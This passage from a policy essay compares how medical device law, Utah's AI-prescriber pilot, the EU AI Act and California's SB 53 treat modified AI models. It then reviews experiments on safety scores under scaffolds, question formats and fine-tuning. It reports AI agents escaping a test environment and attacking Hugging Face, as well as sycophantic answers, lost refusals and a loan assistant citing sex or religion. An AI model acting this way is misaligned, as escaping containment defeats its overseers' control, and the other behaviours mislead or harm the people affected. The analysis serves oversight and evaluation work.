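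*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later tests of the same model gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, though those studies may also have differed in their methods. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the original model in the background at four health systems and used one definition of sepsis throughout. The AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The original model has fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so the software was the same everywhere. Most of the difference must therefore have come from the patients and from how each system treated them and kept its records.

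The 2026 study mainly tested Epic's second version, released in 2022. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. Across 227,091 hospital visits, Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. This time an outside test broadly confirmed the developer's figures, probably in part because each health system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. Epic had also switched to the definition of sepsis that the researchers used to score it.

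Even so, no hospital could safely have copied another's settings. The alert threshold that detected 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more cases than it expected, with no sign of a problem. At the thresholds that detected 60% of cases, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis ranged from 13% at Michigan to 26% in Oregon.

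The results also exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the criteria within an hour and before a blood count was available. The figures may therefore not apply to a hospital that hopes to catch sepsis on arrival.

Wong and colleagues recommend that each institution test the model on its own patients. A large health system can do this quickly. Emory's six hospitals recorded 1,880 sepsis cases in two months, while MetroHealth needed about a year to record a similar number. A small rural hospital would need much longer, so some hospitals will have to rely on results from similar ones. Those results should at least come from the same version of the model. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model, so the better results for its successor don't apply to them.

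### Utah's narrow permission for an AI prescriber

Utah has tried to make local evidence part of the permission. The state can temporarily relax some rules for companies testing AI services. In October 2026 it let Nolla Health use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists this as one of three new pilots, along with one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

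The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Supervision loosens in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. From then on, physicians check a weekly sample.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits this permission to 12 months from the day the service opens, unless the state extends it. Nolla may offer only the services in its written proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment to it. Nolla can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI causes.

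How well the stages work depends on what each one shows about the next. A physician protects the first 100 patients, so their good health would be weak evidence about the AI. How often the physician changes or rejects the AI's choice is more useful. If the physician never does so for a serious reason, the AI's rate of serious errors is probably below about 3%, since a 3% rate would produce at least one serious error in 100 patients about 95% of the time. This assumes that the physician would notice every serious error, but someone who has approved 80 good prescriptions in a row may read the next one less carefully.

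In the second stage the AI acts alone for the first time, and a clean record over all 500 patients would bring the figure down to about 0.6%. But a physician who reads the file afterwards mainly sees what the AI asked and wrote down. If the AI mistook another skin disease for acne, or didn't ask about an allergy, the file might look fine. Nolla could find more of these errors by contacting patients a few weeks later and asking whether the treatment worked.

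The weekly samples are unlikely to catch a rare error, but they can reveal a gradual change in the AI's decisions or in the kind of patient who uses the service. Larger samples would reveal such a change sooner.

All of this evidence concerns one configuration. If Nolla replaced the underlying model after the 400th patient, the record so far would describe a different system, and it would be sensible to restart the count, or at least to return to approval in advance for a while. The record would also be of little use for other drugs. Even a perfect year with acne creams would not justify letting the AI prescribe isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

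### What companies may say about a clearance

Nolla may say publicly that it is taking part in the pilot, but it may not imply in its advertising that Utah endorses it. The agreement grants relief from certain rules but "does not constitute an endorsement or approval".

Federal law has a similar rule for medical devices. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, a finding of substantial equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval of the device". A company commits misbranding if it creates the impression that a device is officially approved because the company complied with the 510(k) process. No equivalent rule covers AI developers' safety reports, and one would be useful.

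The rule stops companies from exaggerating how strong a clearance is, but does less to stop them exaggerating what it covers. A company can accurately advertise a product as "FDA-cleared" and leave buyers to guess which use and version were cleared. In *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023) compared the marketing of 119 devices with their clearance summaries. They judged the marketing to be at odds with the clearance for 12.6% of the devices and debatable for another 6.7%, typically because the company advertised AI that the summary did not mention. Companies could prevent much of this by naming the authorised use and software version wherever they mention a clearance.

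### Speed and drift

Manufacturers argue that slow reviews harm patients too. If a new device finds cancers that doctors miss, some people will die while the FDA reviews it. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The median AI device that went through De Novo in 2024 took 372 days, about seven months longer than the median 510(k). Some of that gap exists because De Novo devices are new and need more scrutiny, but requiring every update to go through De Novo would delay good updates.

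Critics worry more about drift, in which a device gets worse after its review because the conditions it is used in have changed. For example, the software may make more mistakes after a hospital buys new scanners or starts to treat older patients, even though nobody has changed the software. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A 510(k) clearance has no end date, unlike Utah's permission for Nolla. Some critics want the FDA to have new powers to monitor AI devices after release, while others think its existing powers are enough. The FDA has considered exempting several types of AI radiology device from the 510(k) requirement.

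Generative AI makes the disagreement more urgent, because a chatbot can invent facts and its answers can vary with its setting. The FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device by June 2026. In August the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess such devices before release and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 responses, with widely differing views.

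The FDA could accept much of both the case for speed and the case about drift, because the first is strongest for updates that a manufacturer can test against a fixed standard and the second for what happens in hospitals afterwards. The 2022 law already lets the agency attach performance requirements to a change control plan and require notification if a device does not work as intended. It could use those powers to make manufacturers report how each updated version performs at a range of hospitals, including some that supplied no data for training or testing.

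## European and Californian rules on modified models

Under the European Union's AI Act, as under American medical device law, a product needs a new assessment if it changes enough after the first one. The Act has one set of rules for finished AI systems and another for the general-purpose models inside them. California regulates only the most advanced models and lets each large developer decide how much change requires a new report.

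### Changes to a high-risk system

The AI Act's main rules for AI systems apply to "high-risk" ones, such as software for choosing job applicants, marking exams or assisting the police. Before selling such a system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

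Article 3 of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system is on the market or in use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter its intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using it.

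Suppose a company sells software that ranks written applications for sales jobs. It doesn't have to reassess the software after fixing a spelling mistake on a button, but it almost certainly has to if it adds a feature that scores video interviews, because its old evidence on accuracy and bias no longer covers what the software does.

A provider can avoid some new assessments by planning changes in advance. The Act states this exemption most explicitly for systems that keep learning in use. A change to such a system is not substantial if the provider had decided on it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles the predetermined change control plans that the FDA accepts for medical devices. The FDA has to authorise those plans, but a European provider that assesses its own system also assesses its own plan.

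Customers can take on the provider's duties too. If an employer sets up an ordinary office chatbot to sort job applicants, the chatbot becomes a high-risk system and Article 25 makes the employer its provider. The same happens to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts their own name on it. This is a good answer to the argument that a product approved for one use must be fine for another, because whoever changes the use has to supply the evidence. The original provider must normally help with information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. In that case, the employer could have obligations it can't meet.

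None of these rules is fully in force yet. Under the 2026 amendments, they apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Most systems on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. This spares companies from reassessing every old product, but it also gives them a reason not to improve those products.

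### Which versions count as the same general-purpose model

The European rules for general-purpose models already apply. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, the stage in which it learns from a huge collection of data. Anything the same developer later builds from that run counts as the same model, even if it has a new name or number. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google built on 3 Pro, may well be the same model as 3 Pro under European law.

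A version is regulated whether it is a modified model or a new one. A developer that changes an existing model has to keep its documents up to date, while one that trains a new model has to write new ones.

The guidelines are more lenient towards a company that modifies somebody else's model. As a rough test, such a company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If training the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of a fixed number instead. For the most advanced models that number is 10^25 operations, above which the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk".

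The threshold is easy to apply and protects small companies that adapt a model for uses such as customer service. But computation is a poor measure of how much a modification matters for safety. Fine-tuning with 10^22 operations would use a thousandth of the computation needed to reach the threshold in this example, yet it could undo much of a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The Commission expected few modifiers to reach the threshold at first.

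The original developer carries part of this risk. Under the Code of Practice, described below, the developer's safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, to a degree that suits how it releases the model. This helps most when the developer still controls access, because it can't withdraw published weights if someone removes the safeguards.

### The reference-model clause

Developers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its rules for models with systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, include the most detailed official conditions for relying on one model's assessment when releasing another.

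The earlier model has to qualify as a "safe reference model", which takes three things:

1. The developer has put it through a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 qualifies without any of this.
2. The developer knows enough about it. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. For another company's model, it requires all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights.
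3. Nobody has other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then has to count as "similarly safe or safer":

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, both of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer can ignore a minor increase that adds no material risk.
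3. The developer knows of no difference in "capabilities, propensities, and safety mitigations" that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think it is greater. (Propensities are a model's tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive.)

Developers also have to leave a margin for uncertainty, such as measurement error. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model can qualify on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

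Meeting these conditions takes more than arguing that a model is safe because it is less capable, since they also cover behaviour and safeguards. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which beat its reference model on all ten scores that Google published, would have had trouble meeting the second condition.

A model that meets the conditions gets four kinds of relief:

- The developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test it for that risk.
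- It doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release to study that risk.
- It can skip the six-monthly report updates that the Code requires for a company's most capable models, provided the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified.
- It doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model.

The developer still has to identify and analyse the risks, run its own evaluations, maintain safeguards and report serious incidents. It must also send the AI Office a report justifying its use of the clause. The exemption therefore mainly removes outside checks and public information, and much less of the company's own work.

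### When a report has to change

The Code of Practice requires a developer to state in its report "the reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold. This comes close to requiring a written limit on where those reasons apply. The report must also include the system prompt and describe the versions on the market, including any differences in their safeguards and risks. Few published system cards describe configuration in this much detail.

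A developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. This can happen when one of the stated conditions comes true or when the model changes materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computation per answer. It can also happen when people's use of the model changes materially, when serious incidents occur, or when new research casts doubt on the old tests. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

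The Code names computing effort, so it covers products such as OpenAI's Pro modes. The word "materially" still leaves room for judgement, and a developer would need at least a few measurements to know whether it applied to a Pro mode.

Incidents involving a "similar model" can also require an update, and the Code counts reference models as similar. If a reference model is involved in such an incident, the developer has to reconsider the models that it approved by comparison. Anthropic's voluntary reports are not as explicit about how a changed rating for one model affects the models that had relied on it.

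The main drawback is that the full report goes to the AI Office but usually isn't public. A hospital or bank that builds on a model would benefit from seeing the list of conditions more than almost anyone, because its own changes may break them.

### A successor that gains a new tool

Suppose a company has fully assessed model A with the help of outside evaluators. A can write code but can't run it. The company then trains model B from scratch. On short automated tests of general knowledge, biology and hacking, B gets the same scores as A. But the company sells B with a tool that lets it log in to other computers and run commands on them for hours.

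B meets the second condition, but this shows very little. Under the Code, developers should test a model with the tools it will have when deployed, so the company should have tested B with the tool switched on. If the benchmarks consist of written questions, B would probably get the same score with or without the tool.

The result is clearer under the first condition. The obvious danger with A is that a criminal uses its advice to break into a network. B could break in by itself, or do damage while carrying out an innocent task badly. These scenarios differ from A's, so B should fail the comparison for cyberattacks and probably also for loss of control.

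The third condition ought to lead to the same result, but it lists capabilities, propensities and safeguards without mentioning "affordances", the category in which the Code elsewhere places access to tools. The company's lawyers could therefore argue that the tool is not a relevant difference. That argument should fail, because the condition also excludes a model if there are any "other reasonable grounds" to think the risk is greater. Adding "affordances" to the list would have prevented the argument.

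For biological weapons, B might still qualify. A tool for running commands doesn't give anyone the knowledge to grow a virus, so the company could reasonably skip having outside biologists test B. It would have to reconsider if the same tool could operate laboratory equipment or place orders with suppliers.

If the company had given the tool to A instead, it would have no second model to compare. The company would have to decide whether the tool materially changed what A could do and, if so, assess A again before releasing the change. A sensible reading of the Code leads to new cyber testing in both cases.

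### Whether the exemption saves effort or builds chains

The argument for the exemption is that few people can do this testing. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most risks. Google released nine general-purpose Gemini 3 models in less than ten months. If one outside team had spent 20 business days on each, it would have needed 180 of the roughly 205 business days in that period to test for one kind of risk at one company. The team would have spent much of that time on models weaker than ones it had already tested.

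The number of regulated models is also likely to grow. The experts who led the drafting assumed the rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations could soon include hundreds of models, most of them far from the most advanced. Without something like the reference-model clause, evaluators and officials would spend their time on ordinary models and have less for dangerous ones.

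Critics can reply that the clause invites chains of reliance, in which a developer uses A to justify B, then B to justify C, and nobody outside the company has tested B or C. The Code doesn't clearly say whether this is allowed. A reference model must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process", and the Code describes exempted models as having skipped parts of that process. On that reading, B can't be a reference model, so the developer can't use it to justify C. But a developer could argue that B qualifies because it completed everything the Code required of it.

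If the second reading is right, small increases could add up across releases, as they can in a chain of medical devices. Unlike Google's framework, the Code does not explicitly require each version to be compared with the last fully assessed one.

Chains would also slow corrections. When a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to do the work it had skipped. Suppose B relies on A and C relies on B. If A loses its status in January, B's developer has until July. If B keeps its status until then, C's developer has until the following January, a year after the problem with A came to light. The duty to update reports after incidents should shorten this delay, but the only deadline for an update is "a reasonable amount of time".

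Even the first model in a chain may have had no outside testing. Under the Code, a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without any assessment, and a developer that looks for qualified evaluators but finds none may go ahead without them. The old models matter less as references each year, because a new model has to score no higher than they do. But a company that releases a small, cheap model in 2027 could still compare it with a model from early 2025 that nobody outside the company had examined.

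The argument about saving effort seems the stronger of the two. The AI Office could answer most of the objection and keep the savings by issuing guidance that a model can serve as a reference for a risk only if independent evaluators have tested that same model for that risk. Developers would need one properly tested model at the top of each family, which they usually already have.

### California's "substantially modified" models

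California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It addresses catastrophic risks, such as an incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The report is due before or at release, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

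Under California's law, a large developer's safety framework has to define when its models are "substantially modified enough to require" a report, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The law itself sets no threshold, but the developer has to follow the framework it has published.

Letting a company write its own definition has some merit, because the company knows its own models. Its definition could mention specific tests or tools, and so be more precise than anything a legislature would write. Outsiders can also hold the company to the definition once it is published. But a company could choose a definition based only on training computation, and then add tools, memory and computing effort for years without a new report. The European Code names two of those changes as possible reasons for an update, regardless of the developer's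 preference.

Smaller developers also have to report on substantially modified frontier models, but only the largest companies have to publish a framework, so a smaller developer does not have to tell anyone what it takes "substantially modified" to mean.

Officials can't easily tighten the terms of SB 53. Earlier drafts let the Attorney General make rules about some definitions, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that in the final version the Department of Technology only recommends changes to the Legislature. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The law is meant to let companies design their own precautions while the government checks their claims, but the government has little to check if a definition is vague. New York and Illinois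 have already adopted similar legal frameworks.

### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with several releases in 2026. The first was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI placed in its "high" category for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

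OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for long periods. According to OpenAI, indirect tests and its own experts' judgement showed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

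The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the group doubted that OpenAI could rule out autonomy in the new one. This reverses the reference-model argument, using the older model as evidence of risk in the newer one instead of evidence of safety. The reversed argument works well because a more capable successor usually keeps its predecessor's abilities. It doesn't settle the dispute, since a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of whatever OpenAI means by long-range autonomy. But OpenAI should have had to explain why its newer model would have less of this ability than the older one, or why the older one's score was not enough to show long-range autonomy.

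The second set of allegations came in September. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the new law, promising to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

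OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices matched the law. This defence is reasonable for cyberattacks, where OpenAI had rated Astra "critical", the highest level. It is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess.

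Neither dispute tests what "substantially modified" means. The February dispute was about whether OpenAI had applied the safeguards its framework required, and the September one was about whether it had published the ratings it had promised. GPT-5.6 comes closest to testing the term, because it followed a preview of the same model by about a month. OpenAI could have argued that the final version was too similar to the preview to need its own tiers, and someone would then have had to interpret the law's rule on modified versions. OpenAI did not make that argument in its reported replies, and it had published no tiers for the preview either.

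### Official action

In February, California's Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has since acted against OpenAI over a separate incident in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The office opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. It was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with state law, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

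California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of the Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate containment or monitoring, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) includes no comment from OpenAI.

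In the lawsuit, the state alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during training and experiments. If so, evidence that the public versions are safe is of little use in judging the versions that attacked Hugging Face, even where the underlying weights are similar. The lawsuit isn't about whether a modified version needed its own report before release.

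Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover that attack. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### Penalties

| Rule | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Use so far |
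|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None possible until the duties apply |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission, through the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | No fine publicly known |
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | $1 million per violation | No penalty publicly known |

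Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models by demanding information, getting access to models and ordering recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Because the Code is voluntary, the Commission can't fine a developer merely for misusing the reference-model clause. It would have to show that the developer had broken the Act itself, and a developer that wrongly skipped an evaluation might still argue that it had managed the risk another way.

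The maximum fines under the two laws are very different. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine would be €600 million. If a Californian court treated each of the three releases in the September allegations as one violation, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million. A company that spends far more than that on developing a model has little financial reason to delay a release while it works out whether the new version is "substantially modified", though it may still want to avoid a public finding that it broke the law.

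## Experiments on whether safety results survive a change of scaffold, question format or weights

The laws in Europe and California leave developers to judge whether a change to a model is large enough to matter. Researchers have measured how safety scores respond to routine changes such as a new scaffold, further training on harmless data, compression and more computation per answer. Some of these changes barely affected the average score, but the same change often made one model safer and another less safe.

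### Six models in three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras of Harvard University tested whether a model's good behaviour carries over to a new scaffold. Gringras gave six leading models the same test items directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, which left less room to pick convenient results afterwards.

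The items came from four tests of everyday good behaviour:

- *Bias.* BBQ has 800 questions about short passages, and a model does badly if it fills gaps in a passage with stereotypes.
- *Truthfulness.* TruthfulQA has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.
- *Refusals.* A model should refuse 125 of these 500 requests and answer the other 375, which only look dangerous.
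- *Sycophancy.* These 500 questions ask for an opinion after the user has made their own view clear. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear.

The scaffolds were simple versions of common designs:

- *ReAct.* The model reasons, uses a tool and looks at the result, for up to five rounds. Its tools were a calculator, a notepad and a search of the question's own text.
- *Multi-agent.* A second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, looking for unsafe, biased or false content. The first copy can then revise it once.
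- *Map-reduce.* The model splits the question into smaller ones. Separate copies answer these, each seeing only its own part, and a final copy combines their answers with the original question in front of it.

Across all models and tests, 75.9% of answers were safe in direct use, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold. Gringras decided in advance to treat differences within 2 percentage points as negligible, and both scaffolds met that standard. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

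Much of that drop was a side effect of how map-reduce handles multiple-choice questions, which made up three of the four tests. When the model split a question, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold and found that 75 of them included options, but only 8 of the 423 sub-questions did. The final copy of the model therefore usually had to choose between options that the other copies had not been given.

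Restoring the answer options helped most models. On 200 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers in direct use, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce and the options restored. GPT-5.2 recovered only 40% of its loss, and Llama 4 recovered none. The restored version also included an instruction for each copy to consider the options, which may explain some of the improvement. Extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the original drop, because scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points when models reasoned step by step without splitting the question.

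Real users seldom supply answer options, so losing them matters less outside a test. But the same scaffold could also drop important details from a user's question. If a patient asks about a painkiller and mentions kidney disease, a copy of the model that sees only a sub-question about the usual dose may give a dangerous answer.

### What the averages hide

The table gives each model's share of safe answers in direct use, followed by the change in percentage points with each scaffold. Gemini's figures leave out sycophancy because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered those questions instead.

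| Model | Direct use | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |

Even with the two scaffolds that had negligible effects on average, half of the models' scores changed by more than 2 points. The totals also obscure changes within a single model. Llama 4's total barely changed with map-reduce, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. Those requests had no answer options to lose, so missing options can't explain this change in behaviour.

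The sycophancy questions produced the sharpest contrast. Switching from direct use to map-reduce lowered the rate at which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion from 49.0% to 32.2%, and raised Llama 4's rate from 11.0% to 29.8%. Opus's rate was more than four times Llama's in direct use, but almost the same with map-reduce. The average for the five models tested changed by only 0.4 points.

Gringras has a possible explanation. When Opus split up a question, its sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions about half the time, compared with about a quarter for Llama. Answers that followed such mentions were more often sycophantic. This is only a correlation, and nobody has yet tested whether removing the mentions would reduce sycophancy.

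A scaffold's instructions can affect scores more than its number of steps. In a follow-up, Gringras compared scaffolds that each made four calls to the model but gave it different instructions. Mild instructions changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points. Strict instructions to look for bias lowered every model's score, from a drop of 2.3 points for Opus to 22 for Mistral. The models became too cautious, often answering that they couldn't tell even when the passage contained the answer.

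These findings support some reuse of old results. If a developer moves a model into a simple loop that passes on the whole request, its earlier scores are a reasonable rough guide, and the testers' time may be better spent elsewhere. However, a company deploys a particular model rather than the average of six, and it could not have predicted from the other models' results how map-reduce would affect Llama 4 or Opus, so it needs to test its own model in its own scaffold. Before that, it can easily check the logs to see whether the full request and the safety instructions reach every copy of the model, as Gringras recommends.

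The small effect of ReAct is weaker evidence for reuse than it looks. The models used a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs for which Gringras had records, and the scaffold called a model again only after the model had used a tool. Most runs were therefore close to direct use, and we can learn little from them about an assistant that reads strangers' emails and sends replies.

The bad result for map-reduce may not apply to every map-reduce product. In a small trial with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's version lost 28 points, while a version built in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, lost 4. The LangChain version showed every copy of the model the original question.

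None of the four tests measures whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, or whether it would sabotage its developer. Gringras left these out partly because the results could reveal new ways to attack a model. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. This could have favoured Opus in ways that are hard to detect. Excluding Opus shrinks the average loss from map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points, so the main finding still holds without that model.

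### The same question in two formats

After finding the missing options, Gringras tested how much the question format mattered in general. Five models answered 220 matched items, once with options to choose from and once in their own words. Without the options, the share of safe answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ, from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 9.2 points.

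The question format changed which model resisted sycophancy most often. GPT-5.2 came first on multiple-choice questions (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus), but Opus came first when the models answered in their own words (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2). A buyer who used multiple-choice scores to choose the less sycophantic model for a chatbot could therefore pick the wrong one.

These gaps of roughly 5 to 20 points combine any change in behaviour with a difference in scoring. Software recorded the chosen option in one format, while another AI model judged the written answers in the other, so a lenient judge would widen the gap. An audit of 30 written BBQ answers found no sign of leniency, but the sample was small and the auditor was also an AI model. The scoring method mattered in the scaffold experiment, where Gringras found that detecting refusals by keywords instead of using an AI judge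 would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

Written answers can also look less safe than multiple-choice ones. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model. These versions avoided the biased option in about 97% of ambiguous multiple-choice questions. But when they were given open-ended requests that left room for a stereotype, about one answer in four contained one. The requests differed from the multiple-choice questions in more than format, so this isn't a pure comparison of formats. Still, a good multiple-choice score for bias can't replace a test of what the model writes.

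### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it better at law or medicine. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues report that earlier researchers found fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training even when the examples were harmless. Those earlier experiments began in 2023 and used models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Newer studies have measured how much the effect varies.

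*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four small open models on up to five kinds of ordinary data, with one pass through each dataset. It then measured how often the models refused harmful requests, averaged over seven benchmarks. The table gives each model's refusal rate before fine-tuning and the change in percentage points afterwards.

| Model | Before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
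|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Fine-tuning on maths barely reduced refusals in any model, but the effect of fine-tuning on code ranged from almost nothing to the loss of most refusals. A developer who had fine-tuned Qwen on code and found no problem would have been badly wrong to assume the same about Llama 3.2. These are single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance, but a fall of 64.5 points probably isn't.

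General tests can also miss damage in the area where a company will use the model. After Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusals on a general test fell by only 4 points. But on prompts designed to make it break fair-lending rules, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that justified a decision by traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The model was unfit for the job even before this training, and a bank that relied on the general score would have missed that too. The percentages suggest that the fair-lending test had only about two dozen prompts.

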